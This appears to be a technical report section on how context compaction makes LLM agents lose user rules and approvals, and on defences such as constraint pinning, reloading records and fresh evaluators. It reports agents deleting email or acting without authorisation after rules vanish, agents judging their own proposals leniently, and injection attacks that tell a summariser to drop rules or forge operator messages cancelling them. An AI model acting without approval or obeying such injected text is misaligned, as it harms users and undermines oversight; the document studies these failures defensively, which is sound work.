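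Adding triggers raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If three independent triggers each fire on 5% of sound contexts, at least one will fire on 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. Using a trigger that takes little compute to start a more precise check reduces false alarms. If compaction is the trigger and occurs in 20% of sound contexts, and a probe then wrongly fails 5% of those, only 1% of sound contexts are refreshed unnecessarily. This also lowers the detection rate. If each step catches 90% of the lost instructions that reach it, together they catch 81%.

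This works only when the second check can detect the fault that the first one suspects. A factual probe would wrongly clear an evaluator that is biased towards its own work, so self-review should lead directly to a fresh context. A short rule for an agent like Yue's might read:

1. **At the length limit:** refresh the context before the next decision.
2. **After every compaction:** before the next action that changes anything, ask about the constraint, target and approval. If an answer is wrong, refresh and ask again. If it is still wrong, stop and ask the user.
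3. **If an earlier verdict on the item is visible:** remove it and judge the item in a clean context.
4. **If a high-stakes action is the evaluator's own proposal:** use a qualified fresh evaluator, whatever the probes show.
5. **If the agent has read untrusted content:** treat the context as doubtful for every high-stakes action.
6. **After two failures of the same kind:** restart from the user's current instructions and the actual state of the work.
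7. **At any time:** the evaluator may report doubt, but its confidence never switches off another trigger.

In the inbox case, the compaction would have triggered the second item. Without Yue's instruction in its context, the agent would probably have replied that it needed no further permission. The program would then have found her message in the record, and the mismatch would have stopped the deletion. If the probe had missed the problem, the fourth and fifth items would still have covered the deletion.

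A program should apply the rule and log every alarm along with what the follow-up check found, so that the team can estimate both error rates and adjust the thresholds. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, gives some evidence for revising thresholds over time, though Wang's system chose between forecasting methods, which is a different problem from detecting a bad context. Thresholds refitted on earlier results did better than fixed ones on 10 of 16 successive sets of questions. But the gain was small, and using one simple method throughout did almost as well as the refitted system, so a team should adopt an elaborate trigger only if it beats a simple one.

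## Refreshing the context

When a trigger fires, the system can repair the context and let the same evaluator decide. The four main ways to do this range from a one-line reminder to a new session.

| Form | What happens | What it repairs | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate | A program writes the exact fact next to the decision | A missing or buried fact | Conflicting versions, earlier verdicts, leniency towards the evaluator's own action |
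| Reload | A program reads the messages, files or account again and adds the current version | Outdated values, and missing facts that exist in a record | Old versions still in the conversation, and any bias from earlier turns |
| Compact | A model replaces older turns with a summary | Excess length and irrelevant material | Errors and verdicts that the summary repeats |
| Restart | A new session begins from a written handoff | Length, abandoned reasoning and old verdicts | Errors in the handoff, and the model's own blind spots |

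Compaction differs from the other three because the summary normally comes from the context in doubt. The summary can't restore an instruction that context has already lost, and it can lose more. A refresh means repair from trusted records, so compaction counts as one only if something checks the summary against those records.

Lighter methods can also save space. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares compaction with external memory and with clearing old tool results. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), replacing old tool results with placeholders let agents solve as many coding tasks as summarising did, at lower cost. Using placeholders also leaves the user's messages unchanged.

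A restart is the most thorough option. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it neared its context limit, and that compaction alone didn't fix this. Restarting from a written handoff fixed it, but added complexity, token use and delay, and the handoff had to contain enough for the next session to continue. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that workarounds like this can become outdated as models improve, so they are worth retesting with each new model.

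Unlike a fresh evaluator, a restarted agent receives enough information to continue the whole job. If it then proposes the risky action itself, it may again judge the action too leniently because the action appears in its own turn.

### Restating a fact

A reminder is easy to give, but giving it once may not be enough. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model wrote a line with a running count, a code, a sum and a copied token. Its answers stayed in the conversation, so it could get the next count by adding one to the last.

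The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but it miscounted in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record.

Serval then tested whether the model would recover from a wrong count. Around step 100, it changed the count in the model's latest answer to be ten too high. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. In a second version, Serval added the line "last valid counter = N", with the right number, before every later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

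The last experiment combined the irrelevant text with different reminders over 200 steps:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| One correct reminder, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| A correct reminder before every message | 0 of 20 | 0% |

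Fifteen runs received the single reminder. In four of them, the count stayed correct until the end. In another four, it recovered for at least five steps but then failed again. It recovered only briefly in one run and never recovered in five. In the remaining run, the error came too late to tell whether the count would recover. A single correction probably has to compete with all the wrong counts in the model's earlier answers.

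This result comes from one small model doing a very simple count without extended reasoning. The reminder also always came from a perfect source, which a real system may not have. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, all eight runs misidentified a new or repeated record within 25 steps, and the count failed in six. Restating a few exact facts is probably safer than repeating all the instructions.

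A single reminder was also not enough in the inbox experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction*. Restating the user's instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, reduced sessions with unauthorised deletions only from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one session the paper describes, the summary had recast the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, so a reminder to wait would have contradicted the summary. A system should therefore restate the rule before each deletion, and a program should still block deletions that lack approval.

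### Reloading from source records

Reloading is the right fix when the facts may have changed, such as which files exist or which emails match a search. The program should also remove the old version or mark it as outdated, so the two don't conflict. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes memory systems that only added entries. After earlier facts had reversed, these systems did worse than systems with no memory, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate.

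The records have to come from outside the damaged context. Some agents have a separate program that works out their permissions from the user's request. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) compared the permissions that one such program wrote from the original request with those it wrote from the summary after compaction. The second set could allow a recipient that the first had blocked. In the main runs, a small model wrote the summaries. Prompt injections that the permission system Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded afterwards about as often as against an undefended agent.

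A program should also load the relevant saved records itself rather than rely on the agent to read them, because an agent that doesn't know it has lost a rule has little reason to look for it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version of compaction that wrote the full history to a file and gave the agent the file's location. This brought no clear improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

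### How compaction removes rules

Compaction can cause the fault that it is supposed to cure. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often an agent breaks a rule after compaction that it would have followed before. In each test, the conversation contained a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A stretch of ordinary work followed, and then came a request that would break the rule. Chen defined governance decay as

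decay = P(violation | compacted history) − P(violation | full history),

with the same request in both cases. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by reading the recipient's address.

Across seven models and nine tasks, agents never broke the rule when they had the full history. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

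Two further tests isolated the cause. In the first, GLM-5.1 followed the rule every time in a long, uncompacted context, so length alone did not cause the violations. Chen then gave the model a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to zero.

In the second test, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. These are the violation rates, with 15 runs behind each figure:

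| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote summaries that kept the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure, not the agent. That is mostly right, but the agent matters too, since violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model was acting.

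Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which makes the problem worse. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. The losses mainly affected rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. Models usually still refused requests such as revealing a customer's social security number, because their training already discourages it.

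An attacker who controls a document that the agent reads can exploit this weakness by adding an instruction for the summariser to leave the rule out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted Chen's first version of this attack, but violations rose to 65% with a version that included an instruction to drop policy notes to save space.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, reached a similar conclusion with five models and simulated jobs such as restoring a faulty production system. They compared three versions of the context, each in 100 runs. Agents took no unauthorised actions with the full history or with a summary that kept the limits on what they could do. With a summary that left those limits out, they took unauthorised actions in 87% of runs.

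The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% doesn't measure how often ordinary compaction loses them. Keeping the limits doesn't guarantee safety, because in another part of the study, agents that could see them still took an available unauthorised action in 9.3% of runs.

### How often real summaries lose instructions

Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction vary widely. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, summaries and other compaction methods kept 17% of the instructions that researchers had inserted into long conversations, compared with about 81% in the real coding sessions from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

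Part of the difference is that more than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requests, which summaries lose far less often than prohibitions. The inserted instructions were also typically in the first message of a 100,000-token context, and many of the summarisers were small open models. But artificial placement doesn't explain all of the difference, because no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in software issues. A team can't assume either figure applies to its own system and should measure how much its summaries lose.

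The 81% figure covers only the first summary after the user gave the constraint, and more constraints are lost in later summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also tracked three rules against cheating in a programming task. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Once a summary leaves out a rule, the next summary can't copy it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, even though both were prompted to keep constraints that should persist.

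These losses depend on whether the text of the rule survives, whichever method shortens the context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that rewriting the context causes them and that shortening it does not, which seems too simple. In Chen's tests, keeping only the most recent turns involved no rewriting, yet it led to more violations (38%) than a written summary did (26%). Keeping the oldest turn as well reduced violations to zero, because that turn contained the rule.

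### Constraint pinning

The most direct solution is to keep rules out of the summariser's hands. Chen calls this constraint pinning:

1. The program copies each rule into a separate store that compaction can't change.
2. After every compaction, it puts the rules back into the context word for word.
3. At each step, it checks that the context still contains them.

Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models, including under the two basic attacks. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a typical context at the point of compaction. Pinning also didn't make agents too cautious: they completed 99% of permitted actions with it, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary uncompacted context.

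The program first has to find the rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each new user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which then went into the context alongside the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of instructions across the three test settings. When agents had to choose between following and breaking an instruction, they followed it 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time without it, barely better than guessing.

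Asking the main summariser to pay special attention to instructions helped much less. On ordinary chat conversations, the hardest setting, the summariser kept fewer than 40% of instructions, while the separate list kept 90%. The separate model is probably more reliable because it processes one message at a time and doesn't have to select what to cut. It still missed 5% to 10% of instructions, so the user or operator should write the pin directly for a known high-stakes rule.

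Pinning still has weaknesses. A rule that nobody has stated can't be pinned, and a pinned rule can become outdated if the user changes their mind, so the store needs a reliable way to remove entries. Chen also found that a fake operator message cancelling the rule raised violations from zero to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as impossible to override only lowered the rate to 10%. A model can't reliably tell who wrote the text in its context, so a real change to a rule should come through a separate channel, such as a settings page that only the operator can use.

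Approvals need to be recorded as carefully as prohibitions. When memory systems combine old entries, they can keep a claim but lose the limits on how the agent may use it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, and that labelling each entry with its authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions. The record of an approval should show who gave it, in which message, and exactly what it covers. Otherwise, "you can delete these ten newsletters" could turn into "the user approved deleting newsletters".

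### Keeping the agent's place in the task

A summary can contain the right facts and still leave an agent unsure what it has already done. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent can look up most information again. If lost facts were the only problem, compaction should have done little harm there.

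The researchers restored the same point in a task and let the agent continue from either the recent history or a summary. With the summary, it attempted more actions that the environment blocked and repeated more of its earlier calls. They also measured how much agents' next actions in different contexts differed from those they chose with the full history, where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.149 when the context kept the recent turns word for word, 0.233 when it included them only in summary, and 0.289 when it omitted them.

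The effect was larger near the end of a task. Under the tightest limit, agents recognised that it was time to stop in 67% of samples with the full history and 45% with the summary.

Agent designs increasingly keep some of the original text for this reason. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the user's original task and the latest action and result alongside the summary. *FOCUS* (2026) leaves the original request untouched, tells the summariser to copy names and figures exactly, and adds a program-written description of the current state. Keeping the first request doesn't protect instructions the user added later, so these designs still need to pin those.

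Keeping the latest turn helps an agent continue its work, but models are lenient about actions proposed in their own turns. For a high-stakes decision, the program should therefore keep the latest result and move the proposed action out of the agent's turn.

### When to compact

A system can compact its context at fixed intervals, wait until the context is nearly full, or let the model choose when to compact. Compacting earlier leaves less text to summarise each time. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, about 90% of instructions survived compaction in one setting with 10,000 tokens of context, and the share fell as the context grew. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often, and each compaction can lose instructions.

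*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At 160,000, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, while at 380,000, the models that compacted regularly did so about once or twice. The timing made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did better at replicating papers when it compacted later. Its score rose from 0.38 at the lowest threshold to about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

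*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* compared fixed intervals with a model's own choice. At regular points, the model answered a short written rubric, a set of conditions for when to compact. The rubric told it to go ahead when it had finished a part of the task, and to wait if it was in the middle of a derivation or was stuck. It had to quote evidence from its own work for each condition. These are the average accuracy and cost per question on three web research benchmarks:

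| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6%, $0.13 | 54.6%, $0.19 | 48.9%, $0.25 |
| Fixed, at 30% of the window | 41.5%, $0.05 | 59.3%, $0.06 | 54.7%, $0.14 |
| Model's choice, with rubric | 46.4%, $0.07 | 63.9%, $0.08 | 59.2%, $0.13 |

The rubric was essential. Without it, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.0%, no better than with compaction at a fixed point. On maths problems, a small Qwen model's accuracy was also no better without the rubric (40.9%) than with compaction at fixed intervals (41.4%), but it was 45.5% with the rubric.

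The maths tests also show how much a badly timed summary can hurt accuracy. With compaction at fixed intervals, the answer changed from wrong to right after a summary 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. A hypothetical system that skipped compaction whenever its current answer was right would have reached 52.9% accuracy.

These experiments measured whether models got the right answer, not whether they remembered a user's limits. A model can sensibly judge that it has finished part of a task and still omit a prohibition from its summary. For an agent with serious permissions, it is probably best to pin the rules first, let the model suggest a natural stopping point, and have the program force compaction before the context reaches its limit. The program should also avoid compacting between proposing a high-stakes action and deciding on it, unless the context no longer fits.

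### Checking a summary while work continues

Normally, an agent stops while a model writes the summary, then continues from the result. If the summary is wrong, the agent's later behaviour will be consistent with the error, so nothing looks amiss. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, get around this by letting the agent continue from the original context while the summary is being prepared:

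1. When the context reaches the threshold, one process starts writing a summary.
2. Meanwhile, the agent takes its next few steps with the full, original context.
3. A judge model compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts that the agent used.
4. If the summary passes, the agent switches to it and keeps the new steps as well.
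5. If not, the system uses the judge's comments to repair the summary. If it can't, it pauses the agent and compacts in the ordinary way.

For example, an agent had finished removing a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone, but the instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere. In *Slipstream*, the judge could spot the conflict because the agent, continuing with the original context, would leave the second file alone and start testing.

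Slipstream improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, task and threshold, by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on coding and 1.3 to 4.6 on web research. Tasks took 11% to 40% less time. The judge rejected at most 8.5% of summaries. When the researchers removed the judge and kept the parallel processing, most of the time savings remained but accuracy was close to that of ordinary compaction, so the judge was responsible for the accuracy gains. A much smaller judge model worked nearly as well.

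The method is good at catching errors that matter soon. In the researchers' tests, between 88% and 100% of summary errors first affected the agent's behaviour within three steps. But a rule such as "ask before deleting" might not matter for another hundred steps. If the next few steps only involve reading, the judge could accept a summary that has lost the rule. The original context also has to be sound, because the judge uses the agent's behaviour in that context as its standard.

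*CompAct-Bench* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tests a summary by checking whether the agent can still finish its task. This is a good test of usefulness, but an agent may finish the task while ignoring a prohibition. A separate check on the rules is necessary in both cases.

Slipstream also lets the agent keep working in the old context during the check. That is fine for routine compaction, but if the context is already suspect, the system should allow only harmless actions, such as reading, until the refresh is complete.

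### Refreshing before one high-stakes action

Suppose an email agent wants to delete 200 messages, and a trigger has cast doubt on its context. The following procedure combines the repairs above, although nobody has tested the whole sequence:

1. **Hold the action.** The program blocks the deletion and saves the exact command, along with the full conversation.
2. **Collect the records.** It retrieves the user's request, any later instructions and withdrawals, and every approval, all in the user's own words. It then asks the mail server which messages the command would delete.
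3. **Rebuild the context.** The program starts a new context with those records, a short account of progress and the latest tool result. It leaves out earlier verdicts and outdated instructions, and presents the deletion as a proposal for review, outside the evaluator's own turn.
4. **Check what survived.** The program compares the new context with the records, using the table below. It also confirms that any summary is complete, because a summary can fail if its requested length doesn't fit the available context, as happened in *T1*.
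5. **Test the evaluator.** The program runs the probe on constraint, target and approval in a temporary copy of the new context. If an answer is still wrong after one more repair, it stops and asks the user.
6. **Restate the facts and decide.** The program puts the constraint, the approval status and the list of messages directly before the question. It does this for every such decision, even if the evaluator has just answered correctly.
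7. **Check again before acting.** If the evaluator approves, the program reads the mailbox once more. If the affected messages have changed, or the user has sent a new instruction, the earlier decision no longer applies and the process starts again.

| What must survive | Trusted source | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | The user's messages and the pinned rules | Every rule still in force appears word for word, and no withdrawn rule appears as current |
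| Approvals | The user's messages, with sender and time | An actual message approves this action on these items, and the user hasn't withdrawn it |
| Current state | The mail server | The messages in the context match those that the command would delete now |

A program can do most of these comparisons exactly, but it may need a model to judge whether a loosely worded message covers the action. If this is unclear, the program should ask the user. The process should also stop at step 4 if approval is missing, because no evaluator can supply it.

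Even if the user has approved the deletion, the agent proposed it, so the default for a high-stakes action is to use a qualified fresh evaluator at step 6. The refresh is still useful because the new evaluator needs the same verified records.

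## Choosing and testing the fresh evaluator

A fresh evaluator can be the same model in a new session, a different model, or a person. All three avoid the biases of the working context, but they differ in which other mistakes they are likely to share with the agent.

| Fresh evaluator | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new session | The effects of the working conversation | Everything the model doesn't know or tends to get wrong |
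| Different model | Some of the first model's blind spots as well | Blind spots that many models share, and any weaknesses of its own |
| Person | Many errors typical of models | Fatigue, overconfidence, and problems that the display doesn't show |

### The same model in a new session

*Cross-Context Review* compared fresh reviews with reviews in the session that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in total. In one, a function that counted business days treated Saturdays as working days. The model reviewed the pieces in four ways:

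- **Same session:** it reviewed what it had just written.
- **Same session, second review:** it looked again, with its first review still in the context.
- **New session with the request:** it saw the piece and the user's original request.
- **New session, piece only:** it saw nothing but the piece.

*Cross-Context Review* scored the reviews by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review finds. Then

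F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, if a reviewer reports four problems and two of them are among the five planted errors, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. Flagging everything would lower precision, and reporting only the most obvious error would lower recall, so neither strategy would produce a high F1.

These are the averages in the revised version of the paper:

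| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh review of the piece alone beat all three alternatives. The author later audited the records and found that, in one of the three runs of the single same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Those descriptions may not have been the model's real output. Without that run, the fresh review's lead over a single same-session review is 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the new session with the request isn't statistically significant either.

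Only the fresh review's advantage over a second same-session review is robust, and even that varied a lot between runs. The fresh review scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% in its three runs, while the second same-session review scored 18.7%, 22.5% and 23.9%, so the two were nearly equal in the last run. Many of the fresh reviews were also in English, while the same-session ones were in Korean. The program that matched findings to errors compared the findings with Korean descriptions, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

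A second look should take place in a new session, but this experiment doesn't show that one fresh review beats one review in the original session.

This result is much weaker than the one for self-attribution bias, where moving a patch to a new context almost restored the model's ability to separate good code from bad. The tasks may explain the difference. A model rating a patch already has in front of it what it needs to judge, so leniency strongly affects the rating. Finding five errors in a tutorial also depends on how well the model can spot them, and a new session doesn't improve that. Approving or refusing one proposed action is closer to rating the patch.

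Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict improves accuracy little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with a small Qwen3 model on LLMBar. Because the model mostly repeated its own mistakes, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

### A different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up to *Cross-Context Review* by the same author, tested outside models on the same 30 pieces. It used GPT-5.4 as a top-tier reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro as a capable one and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a lightweight one. Each model reviewed the pieces both with and without the original request.

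On their own, the outside reviewers were not significantly better or worse than Claude in a new session. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27% to 29%, compared with Claude's 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24% to 27%, no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session, so using a different model did not help when that model was weak.

Combining reviews from different models made a clearer difference. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found.

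The mixed pair may have found more errors than two Claude reviews only because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. Song checked this by comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be chance. The mixed pair's 56.7% also came from the first run, which was a good one for Claude. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

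The best reviewer also depended on the material. Claude had a higher F1 on code (40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request), while GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Song didn't check whether these differences were statistically significant, but they are a reason to test an evaluator on the kind of work it will judge.

Outside models can also introduce new errors. Song classified 9.4% of these models' false alarms as mistakes caused by the reviewer's own knowledge, most often false claims that a feature or tool did not exist. Such an evaluator could reject a valid command because it did not recognize one of the options.

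A larger study gives better evidence that a checker should differ from the model it checks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge. The models solved the problems, then judged the correctness of their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families.

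Results improved most when a model checked answers from another model family, and least when it checked its own. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the size of the effect may be different for newer models.

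The benefit of a check also depended on the task. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, while checking a half-remembered fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it. This suggests a check could help with decisions like a bulk deletion, because an evaluator that has the user's messages and the list of affected emails mostly has to compare them and doesn't need to recall anything.

### Why evaluators share blind spots

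Two evaluators have correlated errors if one is more likely to be wrong about a case when the other is wrong about it. Song's results show some correlation. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, they would have missed about 54 of the 150 in common, but they missed 65. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two of those 65.

Correlation matters because the case for a second evaluator usually rests on multiplying small numbers. Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of bad actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, both approve a bad action 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂ with correlation ρ,

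P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two evaluators each miss 10% of the time and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%. The second evaluator would then catch about four in ten of the first one's misses, compared with nine in ten if their misses were independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured that correlation in recent models. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs from a safety benchmark, average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

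Researchers often convert such a correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the actual number. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. This describes how much independent evidence the votes contain, and it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Models from different companies still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude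 Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

These results are compatible with the finding that checking works better across families. Lu and colleagues asked whether a checker accepts another model's wrong answer, while Hossain and colleagues and Kohli asked whether two judges fail on the same cases. A model from another family can be a better choice than the agent's own model and still share many of its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports both points. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models in general.

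Nobody has established exactly why models make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same text, developers train them in similar ways, and some wrong answers are attractive to almost any reader. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of the last. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model at 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

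Weak models can make errors that are more independent, but they also make more errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. A panel of both kinds scored higher than the three leading models from different companies on the safety benchmark (71.3% against 68.0%), but lower on RewardBench (91.5% against 93.3%). Independence therefore helps only when the extra evaluator is accurate enough, which fits Song's result for the lightweight reviewer.

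Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people on questions that are sometimes ambiguous, so not every disagreement with that majority is a clear mistake. Even so, a system shouldn't treat approvals from three models as three independent confirmations.

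For one high-stakes decision, a sensible default is a strong model from a different family, in a new session. If the decision justifies paying for two evaluators, the team should choose the two least likely to both approve the same bad case, rather than the two with the best individual scores. Requiring both to approve increases false refusals, so the team also needs to measure those for the pair.

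### A person as the evaluator

Users can say what they want, and no model can do that for them. If it's unclear whether "clean up my inbox" included a folder of old receipts, the user can settle the question in a second. For other decisions, a person is as fallible as any other kind of evaluator, and their error rate can be high. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

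Taking more care doesn't always fix this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents on tasks, some of which contained silent defects (errors that produce no visible failure). The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

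A better display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of a computer-use agent. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

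People also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of that disagreement probably reflects different tolerances for risk, which training would not remove.

A human evaluator has to be qualified for the particular decision. The user is the right person to ask about what they want. Whether a database migration will destroy data is a question for someone who knows databases, has time to examine the migration and has done well on similar cases.

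### The steps of qualification

A qualification test should cover the model, its instructions and the form of the handoff packet together, because even a good model will fail if the packet lacks the material it needs.

1. **Define the decision.** Write down what the evaluator will approve or refuse, and set the highest miss rate and false refusal rate that would be acceptable.
2. **Collect representative cases with known answers.** Take them from real work where possible, and include both good and bad actions.
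3. **Add rare, severe cases.** Ordinary work may contain too few of them to test.
4. **Test at the lengths the evaluator will meet in use,** up to the longest packet it could receive.
5. **Change details that shouldn't matter,** such as layout and wording, and repeat some cases exactly.
6. **Count misses and false refusals separately,** for each important type of case.
7. **Run the current evaluator on the same cases.** Handing over a decision helps only if the fresh evaluator makes fewer or less serious errors.
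8. **Retest when the model or prompt changes.**

For an email agent, the representative cases should include deletions the user clearly approved, deletions nobody approved, approvals that covered only some of the messages, and approvals the user later withdrew. The team can label a case from the records if they settle the answer. Otherwise, at least two people should label it without seeing each other's answers. If they can't agree, the team should leave the case out of the error rates and decide what the policy should be.

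If one action in a hundred is bad, 1,000 representative cases will include only about ten bad ones, and perhaps none of the worst kind. Planting more bad cases gives the team enough to test, but an average over the enlarged set no longer describes normal use. The team can estimate the overall miss rate by weighting each type's miss rate by its share of the bad actions in real work. Suppose an evaluator misses 5% of ordinary bad actions and 20% of serious leaks, and leaks are 5% of all bad actions. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%. That looks acceptable, but the miss rate for serious leaks matters most, so the team should report the 20% separately.

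Planted cases also need checking. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that creates test cases for AI judges. The tool can rewrite a good answer to break the rules, or edit the record of an agent's work step by step until it contains a violation. When the researchers used it to plant violations in 16 agent records, a human reviewer had to correct 14 of them. Without that review, some of the judges' apparent misses might have been correct verdicts on faulty test cases.

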